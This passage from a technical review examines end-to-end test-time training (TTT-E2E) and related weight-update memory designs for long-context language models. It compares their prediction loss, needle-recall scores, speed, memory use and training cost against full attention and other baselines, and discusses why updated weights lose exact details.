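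Their analysis leaves out TTT-E2E. That method has no learned values whose sign could flip, and its inner-loop loss is the next-token loss.

### From layer losses to next-token loss

In a second derivation of TTT-E2E, Tandon and colleagues start from a model that combines sliding-window attention with key-value layers. They make three changes and measure the loss of a 760-million-parameter model after each one.

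| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention, no updates | 2.827 |
| With key-value layers | 2.818 |
| Same, but each layer outputs its prediction of the value directly | 2.819 |
| One next-token loss in place of all the layer losses | 2.806 |
| Larger MLP layers, updated only in the last quarter (TTT-E2E) | 2.805 |

The first change removes the separate query, because the window already supplies recent text and a second pass through the updated memory adds nothing. The second change, which has by far the largest effect, replaces the key-value loss in each layer with a single loss at the end of the network. Each update then directly reduces the errors the model has just made, and the key and value projections are no longer needed. In a key-value layer, the outer loop can only arrange the keys and values in advance so that predicting one from the other should help the model predict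 text.

The last change is mainly meant to reduce computation. Updating even a small MLP in an early block requires backpropagating through every block above it. Updating fewer blocks with larger MLP layers increased the number of changing weights from 18 million to 88 million and halved the time the model took to read the input.

These losses come from 8,000-token texts, which fit inside the attention window. They show that next-token loss is the better target for the updates, but they don't measure the use of distant context. The evidence on distant context comes from longer texts, such as those in the test with one, three, six and twelve updated layers.

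The loss also affects what the weights keep. A key-value layer stores whatever part of a token's value its memory failed to predict, whether or not that helps predict the text. In TTT-E2E, a token the model already predicted with near certainty produces almost no gradient and barely changes the weights, while a word or phrase the model keeps predicting poorly changes them in every batch where it appears.

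## What end-to-end test-time training achieved: prediction loss, recall and cost

TTT-E2E can attend to only the last 8,192 tokens, so almost everything it gains from older text has to come through the weights it updates. To measure that gain, Tandon and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters (which they round to 3 billion), and compared them with six other designs on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

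### The models and the six comparisons

Every model was pre-trained on 8,000-token stretches of filtered web text, then fine-tuned on books at the length it would be tested on. Fine-tuning used 5% as many tokens as pre-training. Tandon and colleagues switched to books because most of the web texts longer than 128,000 tokens were of low quality. The main results come from the largest models, which trained on 164 billion tokens. Each design had one pre-trained model and five fine-tuned versions of it, for lengths of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The reported loss is each version's loss on held-out books of its own length.

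| Design | How it can use text more than 8,192 tokens back |
|---|---|
| Full attention | Looks up any earlier token |
| Sliding-window attention | Only by relaying information from layer to layer |
| Hybrid | One full-attention layer after every five windowed ones |
| Mamba 2, a recurrent network | A state of fixed size, next to windowed attention |
| Gated DeltaNet | A fixed-size matrix of fast weights, next to windowed attention |
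| Key-value test-time training | Small memories that learn to predict values from keys, next to windowed attention |

The comparisons look fair. Tandon and colleagues used the official code for the last three designs, consulted the people who wrote it, and made their own improvements. One lowered the loss of a 760-million-parameter Gated DeltaNet from 2.691 to 2.683 at 32,000 tokens. They searched for the best fine-tuning rate only with full attention, which if anything favours that baseline.

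### Loss up to 128,000 tokens

At 128,000 tokens, the sliding-window model had the highest loss of the seven designs, and TTT-E2E, which is nearly the same model with weight updates, had the lowest. The gap between full attention and the weaker Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet widened as the texts grew longer. TTT-E2E's loss was lower than full attention's by about the same amount at every length. *Learning Long Context at Inference*, a summary of the work, gives this difference as about 0.015 nats, which is a perplexity about 1.5% lower.

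TTT-E2E's lead over full attention is small and depends on choices that have little to do with memory. Switching from the Llama 2 to the Llama 3 tokenizer increased it by about 0.01 for the 3-billion-parameter models. The claim that TTT-E2E keeps pace with full attention is therefore more important than the claim that it does better.

It is less certain whether TTT-E2E would keep pace with full attention in a much larger model. In the smaller models, its lead shrank as the models grew or trained on more text, then mostly levelled off at about 760 million parameters and 48 billion training tokens. Tandon and colleagues conclude that TTT-E2E should follow the same trend as full attention in large commercial training runs, but only three of the five model sizes have 760 million parameters or more, and the lead still shrank slightly across them. Gated DeltaNet showed the same pattern. One explanation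 Tandon and colleagues offer is that Transformers do poorly with too little training, in which case part of the early lead reflects a weak baseline.

The experiment that varied the number of updated layers is better evidence that the fast weights carry information over long distances. Updating six of the 24 layers was enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts, but updating one or three was not. Having fewer fast weights hurt predictions more as the texts got longer, as one would expect if the fast weights were a memory too small for what it has to hold. If the updates only improved predictions in some general way, having fewer fast weights should hurt about equally at every length.

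### How much of the result is distant text

To see how much TTT-E2E gains from distant text, the right comparison is with the sliding-window model, because both can look up the same 8,192 tokens. Its lead over that model on texts of length $T$ has two parts:

$$L_{\text{window}}(T) - L_{\text{TTT}}(T) = \underbrace{\big[L_{\text{window}}(T) - L_{\text{full}}(T)\big]}_{\text{zero at 8,000 tokens, then grows}} + \underbrace{\big[L_{\text{full}}(T) - L_{\text{TTT}}(T)\big]}_{\text{about 0.015 at every length}}$$

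The second part is already there at 8,000 tokens, when the window covers the whole input, so it can't come from distant text. In the 760-million-parameter model, adding the updates at that length lowered the loss by about 0.02. The first part is what a model loses when it can no longer look up older text. TTT-E2E recovers all of it, which is the evidence that its weights hold useful information from text outside the window.

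But the first part probably overstates the value of that text. Fine-tuning on longer texts lowered the loss of every design up to 32,000 tokens. Beyond that, it raised the loss of the sliding-window model, Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and the key-value design. Tandon and colleagues explain that a training batch of a given size contains fewer long texts, which makes each training step noisier. A batch of 2 million tokens, the size in their recipe for the largest model, holds 256 texts of 8,000 tokens but only 16 of 128,000. This noise affects even designs that gain little from the extra text, so it accounts for some of the sliding-window model's deficit at 128,000 tokens. The paper doesn't report how the version fine-tuned at 32,000 tokens performs on the longer books, which would show how much.

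On texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every position. Most of the lead came from the earlier tokens, and the two were almost equal near the end. TTT-E2E was already ahead before its first update, which it makes after reading 1,024 tokens. Until then, the two methods do the same computation and differ only in their trained weights.

Tandon and colleagues give an intuitive explanation for the early lead. A full-attention model has one set of weights that must work for every position from the first token to the 128,000th, which limits how good it can be at any one of them. TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to be good at the first 1,024 tokens, because the updates produce different weights for the rest. This fits the finding that the architecture without updates does no better than full attention. If the explanation is right, the early lead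 comes from specialisation, not from memory.

The early tokens can't account for the whole lead, though. The first 1,024 tokens are less than 1% of a 128,000-token text, so their loss would have to be about 1.9 nats lower per token to produce an average lead of 0.015 on their own. That is implausibly large, so the lead must extend over many thousands of tokens, including some after the first updates.

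Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, read the same curve more critically. They extracted the data from the paper's chart and looked at the first 8,000 positions, before any text has left the window. TTT-E2E's lead is roughly constant over this span, although the model makes several updates within it. If the updates helped the model learn from the text better than attention does, we would expect the lead to grow as the model read more.

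Their own method, by contrast, uses a Transformer with full attention that stops every 256 tokens, processes those tokens again and refines its stored keys and values. Their models start out worse than the ordinary Transformer but overtake it as the text gets longer. On unfamiliar code, the two versions they tested matched the loss that the ordinary model reached with 16,000 tokens of context, using 2.10 and 2.39 times fewer tokens.

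Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is that TTT-E2E has to learn by gradient descent on next-token loss, while their models can learn their own way of updating the cache. The other is that TTT-E2E stores more data for each text than the baseline does, which by itself should help it predict. The extra storage can't explain the lead before the first update, because the fast weights are then the same for every text. Lee and colleagues are also comparing a rival method with their own, at lengths where TTT-E2E has no forgotten text to make up for. Their analysis weakens the claim that TTT-E2E learns better from context than attention does, but not the claim that it makes up for a short window.

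That claim depends on the last part of the curve. Near the end of a 128,000-token text, full attention can look up about 120,000 tokens that TTT-E2E can't, yet TTT-E2E still predicts slightly better. An average over all positions mixes this result with the early lead. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), which trains other models of this kind on 32,000-token texts, reports the loss only at positions beyond 30,000, alongside scores on the RULER retrieval tests. The loss at late positions is a better headline figure for questions about distant context.

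Even the loss at late positions doesn't show how far back the useful text is. The model makes its last update on text that is still in the window, and the fast weights might mostly reflect the last 20,000 or 30,000 tokens. They might also hold mainly the book's style and vocabulary, as Saka concluded about dynamic evaluation. One could test this by replacing the first half of each book with text from another book, as researchers did with older models, and measuring the loss at the end. If the loss hardly changed, the updates would carry much less than 120,000 tokens' worth of information.

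### Recall outside the window

Tandon and colleagues also gave the 3-billion-parameter models three needle tests from RULER, which ask for a passkey, a number or a UUID (a long random identifier). These are the scores at 128,000 tokens:

| Design | Passkey | Number | UUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Sliding-window attention | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
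| Mamba 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Key-value test-time training | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| TTT-E2E | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The scores at shorter lengths show where the remaining 6% comes from. If the tester places the needle at random, the chance that it falls within the last 8,192 tokens is the window's length divided by the text's length. TTT-E2E's passkey scores match that chance closely:

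| Text length | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the needle is in the window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Sliding-window attention | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| TTT-E2E | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

TTT-E2E presumably finds the passkey when it is still inside the attention window and almost never otherwise. The weight updates do not measurably improve recall at any length. After accounting for window size, the model fails on the passkey as badly at 16,000 tokens as at 128,000.

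Only about one in six of the hybrid design's layers has full attention, but at 64,000 tokens it scored 0.69 on the passkey test and 0.89 on the number test, far above what the window alone would give. At 128,000 tokens it still recalled more than TTT-E2E on all three tests, although TTT-E2E had the lower loss. Ranking the two by loss would therefore favor the one with worse recall.

The UUID test results are less clear. Full attention scored only 0.64 at 8,000 tokens, where Gated DeltaNet scored 0.91, but full attention rose to 0.83 at 64,000 tokens. These models are small and were not trained to follow instructions, so some of their failures may have little to do with distance.

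A passkey is too short to affect the average loss, so a model can match full attention on loss without remembering it. The outer loop also does little to train the model to remember passkeys, because it favors only updates that help predict later text. Remembering a character's name or a recurring phrase helps predict many later tokens, but books rarely repeat an arbitrary number from 50,000 tokens earlier, so an update that stored one would use capacity without lowering the loss.

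Tandon and colleagues regard this result as expected because their method aims to compress the text, and they write that compression "leaves out seemingly irrelevant details, such as the target string". They compare this to human memory, since someone who has forgotten the first word of a lecture may still understand the subject better for having attended. On NVIDIA's blog, they compare the updated weights to a brain and text retrieval to a notepad, and argue that an agent's productivity depends mostly on how well it compresses its experience, with the notepad as a supplement.

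The argument is reasonable for a system that also keeps the original text and can search it. It is much weaker if the weights are the only record, because the model then has to select what to keep before the user asks a question. An instruction not to touch the payment module is as short as a passkey and does little to help the model predict the next few thousand tokens of code, so a method that drops passkeys would probably drop the instruction too.

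The defence also depends on the compressed information being useful for more than prediction, which the paper doesn't test. Fang and colleagues found almost no correlation between ordinary perplexity and scores on long-document tasks. The fact that TTT-E2E matches full attention's prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that it would answer questions about a long report equally well.

### Speed, memory and training time

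At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed the input 2.7 times faster than full attention on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. *Learning Long Context at Inference* gives the approximate times below, in milliseconds per 1,000 tokens, taken from the paper's charts. The training times are for a newer chip, the H200.

| | At 8,000 tokens | At 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, full attention | 12 | 70 |
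| Reading, TTT-E2E | 25 | 25 |
| Training, full attention | 80 | 390 |
| Training, TTT-E2E | 250 | 330 |

TTT-E2E would thus read a 128,000-token input in about 3 seconds, and full attention in about 9. On an 8,000-token input, TTT-E2E takes twice as long as full attention because it does the same attention and also computes gradients. If full attention's time per token rises linearly between these two lengths, the methods are equally fast at about 35,000 tokens. Most chat messages are far shorter, so the speed-up matters for long documents and long sessions.

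The NVIDIA post also reports that TTT-E2E is 35 times faster at 2 million tokens. Extending the same straight line gives about 39 times, so the figure is plausible. But it measures only speed, and the paper reports no loss or recall beyond 128,000 tokens.

Between updates, the model writes an answer as fast as an ordinary sliding-window model, and each update would take about 25 milliseconds at the reading speed above. Tandon and colleagues didn't measure writing speed separately, and Lee and colleagues point out that this estimate leaves out the time needed to fetch each user's fast weights from memory. Writing speed usually depends on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Every user has a different copy of the fast weights, so the chip must fetch each copy separately instead of sharing one among all the requests it is serving.

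Lee and colleagues estimate that the 3-billion-parameter model's fast weights take up 1.29 GB per user, and the stored keys and values for 8,192 tokens another 2.5 GB. At that length, TTT-E2E needs about 50% more memory than the ordinary full-attention model, partly because it stores each fast weight in 32 bits and each number in the cache in 16. If both used the same precision, it would need about 26% more. But at 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model's cache grows to about 40 GB, while TTT-E2E still needs less than 4 GB.

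TTT-E2E's main practical weakness is slow training. It took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention on 8,000-token texts, though it was 1.2 times faster on 128,000-token texts. The speedup on long texts saves little time overall because nearly all of the training happens on short ones. With 5 tokens of fine-tuning on 128,000-token texts for every 100 tokens of pre-training, TTT-E2E would take about 2.9 times as long as full attention to train overall, based on these figures. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2 took about 60 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens at every length, less than full attention.

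Tandon and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to write a fast attention program that supports gradients of gradients. The other is to start from an ordinary pre-trained Transformer, so that only the last part of training needs the slow procedure.

Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, argue that many designs of this kind need models trained specially for test-time updates, so developers can't apply them to models already released. They also consider computing full next-token gradients through every updated layer too slow while a model is in use, and replace them with a target within each layer that takes less computation. The strength of this second objection depends on input length, since TTT-E2E reads long texts faster than full attention even with the gradients. The first objection is stronger, given how long the special training takes.

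### Replication, and what remains untested

The closest thing to an independent replication seems to be a small project by the blogger banyan-god, who added TTT-E2E's updated layers to Qwen3-4B, an existing open model. This is the second of the two proposed remedies, and it ran into the problem that the first is meant to solve. With exact gradients of gradients, a GPU with 96 GB of memory could train on texts of only about 1,500 tokens. banyan-god therefore used an approximation that ignores how changing the starting weights would change the updates. The same GPU could then train on 128,000-token texts, but on a simple test problem the approximate gradient was −3.20 where the exact one was −2.56.

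After 60 training steps, switching on the updates lowered perplexity by 4.6% on texts of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and by 6.1% on texts of 32,000. The larger gain at 32,000 tokens may mean that the model benefits more as it reads more, as banyan-god interprets it. But the comparison is with the same model with its updates switched off. Because that model was trained to rely on the updates, it may do worse without them than the original Qwen3-4B would. Most of the gain also appears at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the window still covers the whole text, so about 1.5 percentage points of the gain at 32,000 tokens could come from distant text. These results are from a single early run with no recall test.

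Later work also suggests that a plain sliding window is a stronger baseline than it may seem. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) compared fixed-memory methods on four sets of long-context tasks, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 512-token window averaged 28.2%, compared with 17.9% for a linear-attention version and 57.1% for the original full-attention model. The study did not include TTT-E2E, but its results are a reason to compare TTT-E2E with a sliding window on tasks as well as on loss.

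Anyone could make that comparison for TTT-E2E, because Tandon and colleagues have published their code, training data and several trained models, including the 3-billion-parameter model for 128,000 tokens. But the published models all use TTT-E2E, so a tester would have to retrain the sliding-window and full-attention versions or ask for them.

To check whether the updates disrupt longer outputs, Tandon and colleagues gave each model 8,000 tokens of a book and let it write 8,000 more. They then measured how well a larger model, Qwen3-8B, could predict the result, averaged over 512 texts. TTT-E2E's continuations were somewhat easier to predict than those of full attention, and the researchers read about 20 and found them reasonable. However, predictable text isn't necessarily good, and each sequence was only 16,000 tokens long.

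The experiments did not include instruction-tuned models, question answering over documents or any task that combines many parts of a text. They also did not measure quality on inputs of a million tokens, which current commercial models accept. At that length, the model would have to make far more consecutive updates than its starting weights were trained for.

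## Why weights lose exact details, and designs meant to keep them

TTT-E2E returned a passkey only while the passkey was still inside its attention window. The arithmetic doesn't support the simplest explanation, that the updated weights have no room for 128,000 tokens.

### How much the weights could hold

The 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model updates 88 million weights, which at 16 bits each could hold 1.4 billion bits. That is about 650 times the size of a 128,000-token input. Each token takes 17 bits to identify in a vocabulary of about 128,000, roughly the size of Llama 3's, so the whole input comes to about 2.2 million bits. A seven-digit passkey needs about 23 bits.

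A memory can return less information than its raw storage suggests, because an item is useful only if the right cue retrieves it. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured this usable capacity by training small linear-attention networks on lists of random key-value pairs and then asking for the value paired with each key. A memory of $S$ numbers returned about $S/32$ values correctly, or $S/36$ with a larger vocabulary. The number of parameters outside the memory made little difference. Each value was one of 4,096 tokens, which is 12 bits, so each stored number carried about 0.4 bits of retrievable information.

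The rule also held at a larger scale. It predicted that one layer the size of those in their language models would return about 3,600 pairs. A single DeltaNet layer returned 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token input.

At that rate, 88 million numbers would hold about 2.4 million pairs, or 19 for every token of a 128,000-token input. TTT-E2E stores and updates its memory differently, so its rate may not be the same, but it would have to be about 19 times lower before the memory lacked room for one pair per token.

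### What theory says about fixed-size memory

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a memory of fixed size limits how much a model can copy, while a two-layer Transformer can copy strings exponentially long in the size of the network. The limit comes from counting. A memory of $B$ bits has $2^B$ possible states, and there are $V^n$ strings of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$. If two strings leave the memory in the same state, the model continues both in the same way and gets at least one of them wrong. To copy every string, it therefore needs

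$$B \ge n \log_2 V.$$

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) derives a similar lower bound for exact recall by any model that carries a fixed-size state from token to token.

These proofs assume that the text can be anything and that the model must reproduce it exactly. At 17 bits per token, 1.4 billion bits could store about 83 million tokens, so the limit is far above 128,000 tokens. Ordinary text needs fewer bits per token because much of it is predictable. A loss of 2.8 nats per token, about what the 760-million-parameter models achieved on web text, corresponds to 4 bits per token.

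A lower bound also doesn't show whether a model with enough space will use it. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* reports that larger states improved recall within each family of models, but that some families recalled much less than others at the same state size. Jelassi and colleagues found that pre-trained Transformers were far better than fixed-state models at copying and retrieval. Either a lack of space or a failure to use it could explain this gap.

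### One pass over overlapping items

Items stored in the same weights interfere with one another. In the two-item example used earlier to explain the delta rule, the first key returned 18.4 instead of 10 after one pass. A second pass would bring this down to 13.0 and a third to 11.1, but a model that reads its input only once stays at 18.4.

Raghavan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Take*, worked out how interference grows with the number of items. Suppose a memory stores $N$ pairs in one step, under keys of length 1 with $d$ dimensions. A query equal to key $k_j$ then returns

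$$\eta\, v_j \;+\; \eta \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

The first term is the wanted value, and the second is cross-talk from items with similar keys. If the keys point in random directions and the values don't overlap, the cross-talk has on average $(N-1)/d$ times the energy of the wanted value. With 32 dimensions, the two have equal energy on average at 33 pairs. Repeating the step doesn't help, because in this kind of memory the gradient doesn't depend on what the memory already holds, so repetition scales up the value and the cross-talk equally. The delta rule can improve with repetition because it stores only the remaining error.

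TTT-E2E also learns from its remaining error, but it takes only one step for every 1,024 tokens. A passkey supplies a handful of the 1,024 predictions behind a single step, and up to 127 later steps then change the same weights. A detail seen once plausibly doesn't survive this. Tandon and colleagues varied the batch size, the window and the number of updated layers, but not the number of passes, so their results can't confirm it.

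### What ordinary training rewards

The best evidence suggests that weights lose exact details because keeping them barely improves the training objective. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models of about 340 million parameters on web text and found that only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare two-token phrase seen earlier in the same input. On these tokens, the fixed-state models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than full attention, and on the rest they were almost equal. A gap of 0.2 nats on 1.7% of tokens adds about 0.003 nats to the average loss, so closing it would barely lower the training loss.

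They then tested whether the memory could do better. Each input was a passage written twice, and the score was the share of tokens in the second copy that the model predicted correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, full attention scored 95.4% and DeltaNet 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, no better than when it had never seen the passage. After further training on copying alone, it scored 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. After more training on longer passages, it scored 98% at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768.

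The memory was no larger than before, so its size had not been the obstacle. But the training lowered the model's accuracy on passages it had not seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%. These models use linear attention, so the result may not apply to TTT-E2E. The same explanation likely holds, though, because TTT-E2E's outer loop also trains on ordinary next-token loss.

### Changing what the model writes

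In many key-value memories, the key and the value come from the same token. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) argues that this encourages the memory to store the current token's representation, which is a poor preparation for predicting the next one. Its design takes the value from tokens that come later. It also needs no new layers, because it uses the last matrix of the model's existing MLP layers as the memory and updates it once per chunk, a fixed-length stretch of text:

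$$W^{(i)} = W^{(i-1)} + \eta\, \hat{V}_{[i]}^{\top} Z_{[i]}$$

Here $Z_{[i]}$ holds the keys, which are the layer's intermediate values for chunk $i$, and $\hat{V}_{[i]}$ holds the target values. A developer can add this to a released model with some further training, and the model keeps its full attention.

Ouyang and colleagues use yet another target, the same layer's representation of the next token, after a learned projection. They trained four released models further on long documents, with and without weight updates, and tested them on RULER with inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy.

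| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | Next-token target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

Further training by itself usually hurt, and In-Place TTT did not recover the loss, while the new target more than made up for it. How the model writes to its memory mattered at least as much. Once the model has read the prompt, the method makes one large update that fits all the targets together:

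$$\Delta W = R X^{\top}\,(X X^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the keys, and $R$ is the existing weights' error on the targets. The product $R X^{\top}$ is the plain one-step write, and the inverse corrects for overlap between the keys, the cross-talk described above. Without the inverse, Llama's average fell from 59.7 to 12.6.

The gains more likely come from better use of the cache than from storing the needle in the weights. Llama gained 7.5 points on 32,000-token inputs even though the fit, for speed, uses at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt, about a quarter of the input. The evidence on real documents is limited. On 215 four-option questions from LongBench v2, Llama rose from 25.6%, about what guessing would give, to 31.2%, a gain of 12 correct answers.

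### Letting the question decide

In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested In-Place TTT on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens each. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only from 33.4% to 33.6%. They suspected that irrelevant text was drowning out the relevant text because both were written with the same strength. The benchmark marks which sessions contain the answer, so they could vary the strength separately for relevant and irrelevant text. Writing the chunks with the answer more strongly raised accuracy to 37.8%, while writing the other chunks more strongly lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%.

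In practice the model doesn't know where the answer is, so Select-TTT estimates the location. The method passes each chunk's internal representations through the model's output layer and checks how probable they make the words of the question. If four chunks give the question average losses of 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.2, the default settings multiply their writes by about 2.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The multipliers average 1, so the total amount of writing stays the same, and each is capped at 10 to keep one chunk from dominating.

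Accuracy rose to 37.4% with Llama, close to the result with known answers, although the top-ranked chunk contained the answer only one time in five. On Qwen3-4B, the original model scored 27.2%, In-Place TTT 25.4% and Select-TTT 28.8%. On a second benchmark, LoCoMo, accuracy rose by about one point.

The drawback is that the model must have the question before it updates its weights. A new question about the same history needs new updates, so the weights hold something closer to a search result than a general memory. Wu and colleagues also left the model's attention in place, so the scores don't show what the model could recall from its weights alone.

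### Sharing one memory across layers

Key-value designs usually give each layer its own memory. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, all layers read from and write to a common pool of small memories, and a router picks one for each piece of a token's representation. An early layer can then read what a late layer stored in the previous chunk. The comparison with per-layer memories kept the total memory the same.

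In a model with 760 million parameters, sharing the memory raised the average RULER score from 25.7 to 27.9. All of the gain came at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. At 16,000 and 32,000, the shared memory scored slightly below the private one. In a model with 124 million parameters, sharing helped at every length, and a simpler shared version without a router matched private memories with a sixth to a half of the storage. This is further evidence that memory size is not the main constraint.

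Ordinary training requires little of such a memory. In one test, stopping the 124-million-parameter model from updating its memory raised its loss by only 0.008 nats per token.

### More exact updates

Making one update per chunk is fast but coarse. LaCT, a widely used design of this kind, replaces the separate momentum factors of a chunk's tokens with their average. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) introduces E²-TTT, which computes all gradients at the weights from the start of the chunk, then calculates the exact weights that applying those gradients one token at a time would produce. Each token keeps its own learning rate, momentum and decay.

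The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and a 512-token attention window on texts of about 2,000 tokens. They then hid a passkey in inputs up to eight times as long as those texts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Version | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E²-TTT | 95.6 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.6 |
| Same, with momentum and decay averaged over each chunk | 25.2 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
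| LaCT | 100.0 | 81.0 | 37.4 | 3.0 |
| Attention window only | 26.8 | | 6.8 | 2.8 |

This is the clearest success among the designs that rely on weights for distant text. The averaged version recalled no more than the window alone, but its perplexity on a standard test was slightly lower than E²-TTT's (15.6 versus 15.8).

Small errors in decay compound over the text. To keep half of an item for 16,000 tokens, a memory can fade by at most about 0.004% per token, and for 128,000 tokens by about 0.0005%. Lindqvist and Orvieto found the same sensitivity in single layers trained to copy 4,096 random tokens. Plain linear attention, which has no decay, copied 91.4% of them. Kimi Delta Attention, which learns a separate forgetting factor for each channel of its memory, copied 48.5% with the same amount of storage, because many of its factors did not get close enough to 1.

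The passkey test is easy, however, because its filler repeats the same few sentences. When a number was hidden in ordinary prose, E²-TTT's accuracy fell from 96.8% at 2,000 tokens to 87.6% at 4,000 and 40.6% at 8,000. Varied text presumably fills more of the memory than repeated sentences, which keep writing the same items.

Raghavan and colleagues take several steps per chunk and reshape each one so that similar keys interfere less with one another. In a memory with 32 dimensions, this gave a recall of 0.93 with 32 stored pairs. The standard memory's recall fell to 0.60 with only two pairs. The formula above predicts very little cross-talk there, so something else must have lowered recall. One possible cause is that the standard memory rescales its weights after every step, which gradually replaces old items with new ones.

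Better storage alone was not enough when the key and the value were in different places in the text. Recall stayed at chance (0.10) until the researchers also mixed each token's representation with those of the two tokens before it, which raised recall to 0.92. TTT-E2E shouldn't have this problem, since its loss already links each token to the next. The full model in *Double-Take* reads DNA, so its results are not evidence about recall from text.

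### Training on later questions

If ordinary training rarely rewards recall, another option is to reward it directly. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) trained models on transcripts of simulated text games and asked questions such as where a key is now. The evidence for each answer came at least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes to the game world before the question. Some facts changed, so the model had to remember the latest version. The questions and answers were never added to the continuing transcript.

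The table compares this with the same amount of training on the transcripts alone. BABILong hides simple reasoning problems in long distracting text, and the needle tests come from RULER.

| Model | BABILong: transcripts only | With questions | Needle tests: transcripts only | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, 760 million parameters | 25.6 | 31.1 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 21.2 | 22.5 | 80.2 | 83.5 |
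| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 22.6 | 27.2 | 68.8 | 75.8 |

The inputs were short, up to 8,000 tokens for the first two models and 16,000 for RWKV-7. DeltaNet's gain on BABILong is small enough that it could be chance. Kim and Kothari ran one training seed per model and acknowledge that practice at answering questions and stopping cleanly may explain some of the improvement. They do not claim that the delay itself causes the improvement.

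Lindqvist and Orvieto changed training to reward the use of distant context without adding questions. They repeated some sentences later in the same training text and used a variant of the reweighted loss from Fang and colleagues, which emphasises tokens that depend on longer context. When both changes were applied to the last fifth of training, fixed-state models no longer did worse than an ordinarily trained full-attention model on rare phrases first seen more than 512 tokens back, but average perplexity on two standard tests rose by about 2. Using both changes throughout training raised Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy from 37.2% to 54.4% on needle tests of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens.

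### How close to full attention

In-Place TTT, Select-TTT and the method of Ouyang and colleagues keep full attention, so they can improve on it but not replace it. The table compares full attention with designs that have a fixed-size memory, on the same tests.

| Design and test | Fixed-size memory | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
| *Universal Test-Time Training*, RULER at 4,000 tokens | 54.2 | 41.7 |
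| Same, 8,000 tokens | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Same, 16,000 tokens | 16.0 | 33.4 |
| Same, 32,000 tokens | 10.2 | 23.6 |
| E²-TTT, questions on documents cut to 2,000 tokens | 43.6 | 53.3 |
| Kimi Delta Attention with recall training, extracting facts from documents | 48.9 | 52.1 |

The shared memory did best at 4,000 tokens, but its attention window of 4,096 tokens covers the whole input at that length. At 32,000 tokens, a model with the window and no memory scored 8.6, so adding the memory closed only about a ninth of the gap between that model and full attention. Beyond 32,000 tokens, retrieval fell to the level of the window alone for every fixed-size design in the study, although the shared memory still predicted text better than the window alone up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E also improved prediction without improving retrieval.

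Kimi Delta Attention comes closest to matching full attention, but the full-attention model it was compared with had ordinary training, and recall training also improves full attention. Fixed-size memory beat full attention in one case. After copy training on passages of up to 4,096 tokens, full attention copied perfectly within that range but scored 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet still scored 62% at 16,384. Longer training sequences would probably fix full attention's poor performance at lengths it had not trained on.

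These designs have restored recall of simple items at up to about 16,000 tokens in models of around a billion parameters, but recall is much less reliable when the surrounding text is varied. None of them matches full attention on recall at 32,000 tokens or more. The copying results suggest that the remaining gap is at least partly due to training. TTT-E2E has a far larger memory than a single DeltaNet layer, but none of these studies trained it with an outer loop that rewards recall.

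## Updating a finished model on one long input

TTT-E2E and the other fixed-memory designs need special training before use. Other methods take a released model that was not prepared for weight updates and train it briefly on a single text. Dynamic evaluation, the oldest of these, improved a model's predictions in Saka's runs, but the model still could not answer questions about text that had left the window. The newer methods either keep the text in the window and train the model to search it better, or replace the text with something smaller that the model can answer from.

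### Query-only updates

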